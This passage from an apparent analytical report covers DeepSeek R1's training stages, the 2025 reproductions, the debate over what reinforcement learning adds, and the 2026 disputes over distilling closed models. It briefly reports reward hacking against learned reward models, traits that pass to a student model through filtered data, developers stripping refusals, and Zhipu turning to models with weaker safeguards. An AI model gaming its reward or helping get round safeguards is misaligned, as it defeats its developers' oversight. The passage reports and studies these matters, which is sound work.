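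The value model takes a lot of memory because it has to be trained too. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 gigabytes, and a value model of the same size takes another 512. The reference copy needs only about 64 because it does not change during an update. Removing the value model reduces the total from 1,088 gigabytes to 576. Predicting the reward is also difficult in a long chain of thought, because the model may later correct what it has just written. DeepSeek found that PPO could nearly match GRPO on a mathematics test, but only after careful tuning. Researchers still use the group-relative rule with right-or-wrong rewards, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

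### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages and published the scores for each.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
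| 1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | Fine-tuned the base model again, on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable solutions began as correct attempts by R1-Zero, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more natural style. For stage 3, the model from stage 2 wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

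The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes stage 3 as further training of the model from stage 2, but according to DeepSeek's supplement, the company went back to the original base model. If so, the new model acquired the skills gained through reinforcement learning entirely from text, and anyone with the same text could have transferred them to a different model.

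In stage 4, DeepSeek used learned reward models to score answers that no program could check. The model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used the reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

### What R1 cost

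The reported cost is $294,000, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This figure leaves out the base model, V3. Adding the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still omits salaries, the distilled models and the preparatory experiments, including work on a 30-billion-parameter model. Some of those experiments failed. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. It also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, and searching through possible continuations as chess programs do, but neither worked well at scale. Describing these failures helped other developers avoid repeating them.

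### Small models trained on R1's reasoning

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%, the 7-billion version 55.5% and the 32-billion version 72.6%. GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3%.

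DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning alone would do as well by running more than 10,000 steps of it on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting model scored 47.0%, well below the distilled version. For a small model, copying the reasoning of a stronger one worked better and took less compute.

The examples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, so fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

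These results contrast with the imitation models of 2023, which copied ChatGPT's style without becoming much more capable. The new training examples contained full reasoning, and DeepSeek had checked most of the answers. The base models were also much stronger.

### The reproductions

DeepSeek had published weights, instructions for running the models and a sample of its data, but not the full dataset or the training code. Other groups began to fill these gaps within days.

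#### TinyZero

In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea behind R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to small Qwen base models on a number game called Countdown. The player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, and a short program can check the result. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check them and start again when they failed. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, only guessed. The team put the computing cost at less than $30.

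TinyZero showed that the basic mechanism worked outside DeepSeek. But its model became good at only one narrow kind of puzzle, a much smaller achievement than reproducing R1.

#### s1

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, many of them at Stanford, trained their model s1 by fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. They collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They used Google's closed Gemini model to generate the reasoning for these questions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on that reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

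The score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%. It reached 57% when the team kept the model from stopping early by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to finish. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave about the same result. The Qwen model apparently needed few examples to start using skills it had mostly learned already.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 57% is two problems. Many claims about reasoning models in 2025 relied on differences of this size.

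#### Open-R1

Hugging Face started Open-R1 in late January 2025 to rebuild in public the data and code missing from DeepSeek's R1 release. Its engineers ran R1 on 512 H100 GPUs, which could produce about 300,000 solutions a day. They checked the answers and published a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's reasoning. In May they released a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on 350,000 examples from mathematics, programming and science.

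Hugging Face measured this model's score on AIME 2024 at 52.7%, and that of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size at 51.3%. DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for its model, so the two measurements of that model differed by more than the two models' scores in Hugging Face's tests. Open-R1 had reproduced the distillation stage, which required R1's weights, but had not trained a new R1 from a base model.

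#### DAPO

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a set of changes to the group-relative rule (GRPO), along with their code and 17,000 mathematics problems. They applied reinforcement learning to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, as DeepSeek had done in its comparison. With a straightforward implementation of GRPO, the model scored only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, evidently because R1's paper had left out important details.

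The team closed the gap with four changes:

- It let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, so that the model kept trying different approaches.
- It discarded questions on which all attempts were correct or all were wrong, and drew others until the batch was full.
- It gave every token equal weight, so that long answers had their full influence on training.
- It stopped treating an answer that ran out of space as simply wrong, and used a gradual penalty for length instead.

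The final score was 50%, with about half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. That is only about one problem better than DeepSeek's 47%. The improvement from 30% to 50% is better evidence that these details matter, and other developers could now copy them.

#### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2 had already used the same kind of reward in Tülu 3, which it published in November 2024, before R1 appeared. Lambert, its lead author, records the release in a list of fully open models. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and finished with a stage it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage used PPO on school and competition mathematics and on instructions that a program could check, such as a length limit.

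The gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on school mathematics and from 42.0 to 43.7 on competition mathematics. Ai2 had the method before R1's release, but R1 showed that it could produce much larger gains with a stronger base model, long answers and far more training.

Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the most complete public account of the process from raw text to a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues combined GRPO with several of DAPO's changes. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used 20 servers to generate attempts and eight to update the weights.

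In December 2025 Ai2 continued that run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of the GPU-hours used in the model's main pretraining run.

#### What each project took from others

| Project | Starting weights | Own training | What it needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
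| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base models | Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Meta's pretraining |
| TinyZero | Small Qwen base models | Reinforcement learning on a number game | Alibaba's pretraining, public training software |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Alibaba's pretraining and post-training, Gemini's reasoning |
| Open-R1 | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Fine-tuning on 350,000 examples | Alibaba's pretraining, R1's reasoning |
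| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Alibaba's pretraining |
| Olmo 3 | Random weights | All stages | Reasoning examples from R1 and Qwen models |

Of the six projects, only Olmo 3 pretrained its own base model, and even it fine-tuned that model on reasoning generated by other companies' models. The other five depended on weights from Meta or Alibaba, much as the chat models of 2023 had depended on LLaMA.

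### Does this training add ability?

DeepSeek wrote that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning brings out. If this is right, organisations that copy its method can bring out only the abilities their base model already has. Researchers disagree about how literally to take DeepSeek's claim.

The main evidence for the narrow view comes from Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who published their study in April 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

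pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A large k therefore measures what a model can do occasionally, while k = 1 measures what it does reliably.

The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrowed the range of approaches it tried. Distillation, by contrast, could add solutions that the base model lacked, because it drew on a stronger model's reasoning.

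Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They also saw the pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests.

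Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the DAPO model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 even at 1,024 attempts. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and such judges make mistakes.

In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made the main experimental case that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. They argued that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had, succeeding every time. The gains were largest where the original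 model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original model had already been strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had described.

Nvidia started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from R1's reasoning. In July 2025 Fang Wu and colleagues examined Nvidia's model and others, and found that the training made some new solutions reachable but more often lost solutions that the original model could occasionally find.

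A separate problem with much of the evidence on both sides is that many of the 2025 reproductions used Qwen models, so their gains may not carry over to other base models. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The random rewards seem to have reinforced a useful habit from pretraining, since the model began to reason in computer code more often. Llama and Olmo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

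Judging the gains from training also requires an accurate measure of how well the model performed beforehand. Stoltz and colleagues describe how Chandak and colleagues tried to confirm the gains claimed in seven papers on reinforcement learning. The gains disappeared because the papers had understated the models' performance before training.

Qwen models may have already seen the output of reasoning models. As one control for this, DeepSeek's supplement reports the same experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was released. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

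Short runs in mathematics mostly seem to make existing ability more reliable, while long runs on unfamiliar tasks can probably add something new. The distinction matters less in practice than the dispute suggests. Somebody who can check every answer automatically could sample a base model hundreds of times and keep a correct answer, but most users need the first answer to be right. Reliability also compounds in long tasks. An agent that completes each step correctly 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting through 20 steps without an error. At 98% per step, its chance is 67%, even if it has learned no new skills.

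### Why later developers spent more on this stage

R1's post-training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's whole training run. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October 2026. According to Moonshot's website, it is the existing Kimi K3 model with "substantially larger post-training compute", which the company used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

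This training is attractive partly because the developer can reuse a base model it has already paid for, and partly because the returns seem fairly predictable. In 2024 OpenAI reported steady gains from more reinforcement learning, and in 2026 Moonshot made a similar claim for its own system. By Moonshot's own figures, its score on an internal test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. It also reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

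The group-relative rule fits on one line, and anyone can download software that implements it. Training an agent also requires environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a way to score the result. To train a model to repair software, for example, a developer needs a copy of the faulty program, an isolated computer where the model can run it, and tests that pass only if the repair works. One attempt may take many minutes, and the system has to run thousands at once without leaving expensive GPUs idle.

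DeepSeek ran into this problem with R1. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 scored only 49.2% on a test of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for V3. Moonshot says it had to improve several parts of its system for K3.1 Pro, including the isolated computers, the scheduling of attempts, the handling of long texts and a shared system for checking the quality of environments. Such checks are essential because a model trained on a faulty test may learn to exploit the fault.

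Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November 2026, but the weights do not include the environments used to train the model. Prime Intellect has published its training software and many environments, which gives other developers a starting point. They still have to build or buy a large and varied collection of environments, and pay to run it. A small team can reproduce the method on mathematics problems much more easily than it can a leading agent.

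### Gains that pretraining compute does not reveal

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 had the same pretraining. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and had an estimated rating of 1134 in programming contests, while R1 scored 79.8% and had a rating of 2029. A regulator looking only at pretraining compute would have recorded the same figure for both models, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting every training stage would have made little difference. If the GPUs had worked as fast during R1's post-training as during V3's pretraining, the extra 147,000 GPU-hours would have added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to only 35% of the EU threshold. Lowering a threshold by a factor of ten to allow for post-training, as Heim and Koessler suggest, would have covered both models, along with many less capable ones.

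When a model's weights are open, organisations other than its developer can achieve such gains. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024. Within five months, DeepSeek and the s1 team had each trained a version of it into a much stronger reasoner, and the s1 team needed only seven GPU-hours. Any test in September would have measured what the model could do with the post-training methods known then.

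A cloud provider could notice a reinforcement-learning run such as R1-Zero's, which used 512 GPUs for more than eight days, but could not tell how much more capable the finished model would be. To find out, an authority has to test models after post-training and retest widely used base models when a better method becomes public.

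## 2025 to 2026: training on the outputs of stronger closed models

One of the 2025 reproductions, s1, was trained on reasoning written by Gemini, a closed model. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of collecting closed models' outputs for training on a very large scale. If they are right, a competitor that publishes weights can copy some of a closed model's abilities even when the model's developer keeps its weights private and monitors every request. How much this weakens oversight depends on how much the competitor gains and whether the original model's safeguards are copied too.

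### What a student model can learn

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. Finished answers are the easiest outputs to collect, but they leave out the reasoning, and the imitation models of 2023, which were trained on such answers, learned mostly style. A reasoning trace, the teacher's written chain of thought, is more useful because the student can learn from every step.

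An agent's transcript alternates between the model's commands and the results its tools return. The follower trains the student to predict the teacher's next command from everything before it, and can discard transcripts in which the finished program fails its tests. The student learns, for example, which file to open first or what to try after an error message. It learns less about recovering from mistakes the teacher rarely makes. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts teaches it to recover from these. The teacher can also write tasks for this training and grade attempts that no program can check.

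Training on a closed model's outputs does not give an organisation that model's architecture, training data or training software. The organisation still needs a good base model and the computing power to train it. Someone who stole the closed model's weights would need neither and would immediately have the complete model, including abilities nobody had thought to ask about and any refusals its developer had trained into it.

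Stealing a model's weights also has to succeed only once, while a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs has to collect new ones whenever a better model appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission. Fortune (2026) described the disagreement as a dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

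### The allegations

In a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

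Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said all three had sought help with agents, tool use, coding or reasoning. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to replace politically sensitive answers with ones that would pass Chinese censorship.

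The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formally made the accusation on 23 April. CNAS (2026) quotes its memorandum as finding that "foreign entities, principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. ASIS International reported that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, argued that these entities could release products that appeared comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Even by this account, the copies may not match the originals in other respects.

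Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published three months later, gives much higher totals.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
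|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | – | – |

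The periods differ too much for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half Alibaba's rate. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. The customers apparently did not know this, and they included people working with police and military data.

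The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

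### Replies and independent evidence

The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about a further statement from Anthropic in October.

DeepSeek had answered a narrower version of the charge in 2025. According to Scientific American's article on the *Nature* paper, its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be certain that this account was complete, but he thought other laboratories' results showed that DeepSeek's method probably did not need OpenAI's examples. The agencies' advisory contradicts DeepSeek's account, alleging organised collection from American models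 to train both V3 and R1.

Outsiders cannot verify the totals, because the account records belong to the companies making the accusations. Anthropic says it linked each of the February campaigns to a company with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The agencies also give their judgement in the advisory, though they may have relied partly on the same records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies, supports export controls on chips and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

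AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, barred his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he said that copying Claude's abilities would at best keep narrowing the gap with Claude and would make it hard to overtake. A former ByteDance researcher said that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude. These remarks suggest distillation is common but do not confirm Anthropic's numbers.

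### How much of the progress distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the followers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. Comparing the alleged volumes of distillation with published training runs can give a rough answer.

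DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 examples containing 4.3 billion tokens. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February equal 19% of that number of examples. The 3.4 million attributed to Moonshot are about four times the number of R1 examples, and the 151 million attributed to Alibaba are nearly 190 times that number. The Moonshot and Alibaba totals are therefore large enough to supply a post-training run.

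They are far too small to replace pretraining. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 100 times as many.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so at 50 per task Alibaba's total would cover about 3 million tasks. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in another ten-day period, and Alibaba also had Claude help develop its training systems. But Anthropic can count only the activity it detected on its own service, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

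In the advisory, the agencies also describe DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost as misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The figure does leave out data, but buying the outputs would have added little. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, even the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set would have cost about $65,000. The larger saving would be the money other companies spent developing the teacher model, and there is no obvious way to assign a share of that to a transcript.

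Much of what made DeepSeek-V3 cheap, such as its expert layers and 8-bit arithmetic, could not have come from training on a chatbot's answers. R1-Zero's improvement through reinforcement learning is also hard to attribute mainly to copying, because other teams got similar gains with the same approach. Their success shows that a follower could make much of this progress without the outputs of American models, though it does not prove that DeepSeek never used them.

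The case for distillation is stronger in post-training. In DeepSeek's comparison on a Qwen model, copying R1's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A similar advantage is plausible for coding agents, where good transcripts and reliable graders are expensive to produce. Most of the activity Anthropic described involved reasoning or coding agents. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gives no details.

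In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert thought that distilling from a stronger model can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that most distillation is fairly benign, such as using a model to process and refine existing data. He called the effect of the operations described in Anthropic's February statement "very mixed" and noted that nobody knew how much other use had gone untracked. The Brookings Institution, as cited by Just Security, likewise thought that distillation might partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach the performance of American ones with far less computing.

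On this evidence, distillation probably shortened the followers' post-training, especially for coding and agents. It does not explain how they built their base models, and the published figures do not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the followers' strategy. A better test would be to train two copies of the same large base model, one with a closed model's transcripts and one without, and compare the results.

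### Which traits the student inherits

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. This is certainly true of safeguards that run outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests about weapons. The classifier is a separate program on the host's machines, so training on Claude's answers would not reproduce it.

A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can learn its refusals if the developer collects them, as the imitation models of 2023 learned some of ChatGPT's caution. A developer that collects only successful coding sessions will get few refusals, and one that wants an unrestricted model can delete them. Developers can also add their own safety training. The new model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on what its developer chooses to train it on. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly used Claude to write censorship-safe answers.

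Other traits can pass to a student without anyone choosing them. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an experiment in which they instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model on a filtered set of these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

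The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so Kimi or Qwen would be unlikely to inherit Claude's hidden preferences in this way. The risk is greater when a developer trains one version of a model on the outputs of another, because checking those outputs for unwanted content may not be enough to prevent the effect.

Harmful abilities may spread more easily than safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects. The proposed explanation is that the student model becomes better at reasoning in general. This is plausible, but without the experimental details outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is or how much the student's base model contributed.

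A teacher's safeguards can still limit what a follower collects. Zhipu reportedly tried to obtain cybersecurity material from Claude Fable, but the model's safeguards made the results worse and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. One developer's precautions achieve little if followers can switch to a similarly capable model with fewer restrictions.

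### Composer 2 and the open-weight alternative

A company that cannot afford to pretrain a large model can build on an open-weight one instead of trying to extract one from a closed service. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This gave Cursor a complete base model that it could examine and modify, which a collection of Claude's answers could not provide.

Moonshot could test Kimi K2.5 before publishing it, but those tests could not show how Composer 2 would behave after Cursor's further training. Cursor alone decided what the finished product should do and when to launch it, so it was best placed to test the model and delay it if necessary. Because Cursor offered Composer 2 through its own tool, it could also monitor and correct the model after launch.

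Cursor could not answer every question about the model, however, because a fault might come from Moonshot's training data, which the weights do not reveal. Fireworks AI supplied the platform but would not have learned from that how safe the finished model was. A sensible division of responsibility would make Cursor responsible for the finished model, require it to name the base model at launch, and expect Moonshot to document that base. Here, Moonshot confirmed the connection only after others had reported it.

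A company that builds on open weights may still be drawn into the dispute over distillation. The US agencies allege that Moonshot has used American models to improve Kimi's software engineering since at least mid-2025, and Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. If K2.5 was trained on some of those models' outputs, Cursor may have inherited abilities from Claude or GPT without collecting any outputs itself. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has shown that this happened with K2.5. Still, a model's origins can be hard to trace once several companies have contributed to it.

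### Hiding the reasoning

Closed developers have responded mainly by restricting what customers see. By February 2026, Anthropic had introduced stricter identity checks and classifiers for suspected distillation. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful for training. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, the company limited how new API accounts can edit conversations that contain Claude's reasoning.

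Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collected. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the safeguards' false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

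Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they cannot include activity it failed to detect. The remaining exchanges could still be useful. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges fell by the same percentages, between 1.5 million and 15 million would be left, more than the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. This is a serious limitation because, according to Anthropic, small amounts of data can produce significant gains. The measures probably do more to make copying Claude harder than to prevent it.

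Summarised reasoning traces also make Claude harder for outsiders to study. A full trace may show that a model recognised a test, considered cheating or reached a correct answer by a faulty argument, and a summary can leave this out. Researchers can read the full traces of open-weight reasoning models, but findings about R1 or Olmo 3 may not apply to Claude. A developer could give approved researchers the full traces, but it would then decide who may examine its model.

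Some countermeasures could make outside tests misleading. The US agencies suggest that providers vary their responses to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning or switch them to a weaker model without notice. Safety evaluators, like distillers, may send thousands of similar prompts and ask for step-by-step reasoning, so even a low false-positive rate could affect them far more than ordinary customers. Evaluators might then publish results for a model that Anthropic or OpenAI had deliberately weakened.

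Anthropic has already used hidden restrictions for a related purpose. In June it announced that Fable 5 would become less effective, without telling users, when they used it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said its interventions against distillation would be visible, unlike these. Visibility matters for outside testing because an evaluator who sees a refusal or a change of model can exclude the affected results and ask for access.

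## 2026: who makes near-frontier open-weight models, and how far behind they are

By December 2026, some open-weight models matched closed models released three to six months earlier, at least on one broad index. Chinese companies made most of them. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the capable ones. Amazon released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

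### The developers

Several of these developers are very large companies. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud business, and Xiaomi, which publishes the MiMo models, makes phones and cars. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are even larger.

A company of this size can enter the field quickly. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon built Ergo in about six months, after putting its AI, chip and quantum-computing teams into one group. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Going by the figures in Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, Ergo's layers have the same number of experts as DeepSeek-V3's and use the same number for each token.

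Large companies do not always publish the weights of their best models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, though Meta has published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and the open-weight model scored 9 points lower on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Nvidia has a different incentive because it sells the chips that run open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes the models that Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection each released in October 2026 for companies to run on their own servers.

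Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral are small only compared with OpenAI or Google. Mint (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that investors recently valued Moonshot at about $50 billion and that its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August. Moonshot may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, backs it.

These companies lack computing power on the scale of the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, and DeepSeek 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, more than ten times either figure. The shortage may be getting worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, after the US government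 tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia.

Mistral is further behind. Raschka reports that its Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

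Ai2 and the Swiss public consortium are small by industry standards, and neither leads any of the comparisons below. The Swiss consortium trained a fully open national model on public supercomputers (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the training-data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Outsiders therefore cannot trace the behaviour of the strongest open-weight models back to their training data, which they can do with Olmo 3.

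### Measuring the lag in days

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it on 3 December 2026 with a simple method:

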